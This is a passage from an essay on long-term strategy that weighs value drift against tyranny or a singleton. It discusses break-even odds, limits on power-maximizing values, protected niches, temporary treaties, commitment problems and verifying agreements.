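The founders' identity would matter less if almost anyone with enough power would come to want what was truly good. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed something like this, and so thought that even a global dictatorship could have a good chance of producing a near-ideal future. Forethought's distinction between two kinds of good motive helps explain why this is doubtful. A ruler might want to help the poor because she cares about them, or because she wants to do whatever is best and currently believes that this means helping the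 poor. If she learned that something else mattered more, she would change course only in the second case. A dictator who cared about one particular cause might protect it forever and never ask what else mattered.

People who believe in moral facts might reply that a gamble should aim at the truth, not a compromise. But the religious and secular movements might both say this, and each would still have to persuade or defeat the other.

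### Courses between drift and control

The better the drifting future would be, the more likely a gamble on preventing drift must be to succeed for it to be worth taking. With L = 0.5, modest measures that increased the drifting future's worth from 0.3 to 0.5 would raise the break-even chance of success from 57 to 71 per cent, and an increase from 0.02 to 0.2 would raise it from 37 to 50 per cent. So people who fear both drift and tyranny have good reason to look for such measures.

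One option is to restrain only the most dangerous competitors. A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested allowing any values except power-maximizing ones. Carlsmith thought this would make the problem much easier if few other values threatened to take over. But he also described a steady pressure towards valuing power for its own sake. For example, a foundation that saves money to build hospitals may grow faster if its managers come to care more about the savings than the hospitals. A law against power-maximizers would therefore have to set a limit on how far values can shift towards power, and somebody would have to keep checking that the limit was respected.

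Another member of the audience asked what would happen if a civilisation restrained its own competitors and then met aliens who had not. Carlsmith accepted that it would probably lose, or have to enter a wasteful arms race. Even a perfect singleton would not be safe from such aliens, but he was not very worried, because he suspects life is so rare that we may never meet any.

Protected niches would let some people live outside the competition. The sea protected the Andaman Islanders for a long time, but a future niche would probably need laws, or defences that its neighbours could not easily overcome. Suppose the law reserved 1 per cent of all resources for people who wanted to live much as humans do now. This might preserve most of what matters to someone who mainly wants friendship, music and human families to continue somewhere, but only 1 per cent of what matters to someone who values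 resources linearly.

Temporary agreements limit the damage a mistake can do. Forethought's *Better Futures* includes explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep humanity's options open, along with preventing autocracy, governing space and slowing the growth of AI. A treaty might forbid anyone to settle other stars for 30 years and then lapse unless the parties renewed it. If the ban turned out to be foolish, it would end without a revolution. But the parties might spend the 30 years secretly building ships to launch when it expired.

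Such agreements also face what Assadi calls commitment problems. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over some land. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60 per cent of the land, but the land would make it stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding the rest. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed one remedy for climate treaties, in which every country deposits a large sum and loses it if it breaks the agreement. Assadi thinks this could work for peace treaties too, and considers agreement among several powers a more promising aim than a world government.

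The parties would still have to detect cheating. In 2015 a programming contest asked people to write software for nuclear inspections that looked legitimate but secretly gave false results. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. It would be harder to check what a rival's AI systems valued, because inspectors could not simply weigh or scan values.

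Even an imperfect agreement could make waiting more worthwhile. In the earlier example, an attempt to found a singleton after ten generations had an expected worth of 0.33. If an agreement halved the drift during that time, to 2.5 per cent per generation, the expected worth would rise to 0.46, and people who decided against the attempt would have a better future than they would without the agreement.
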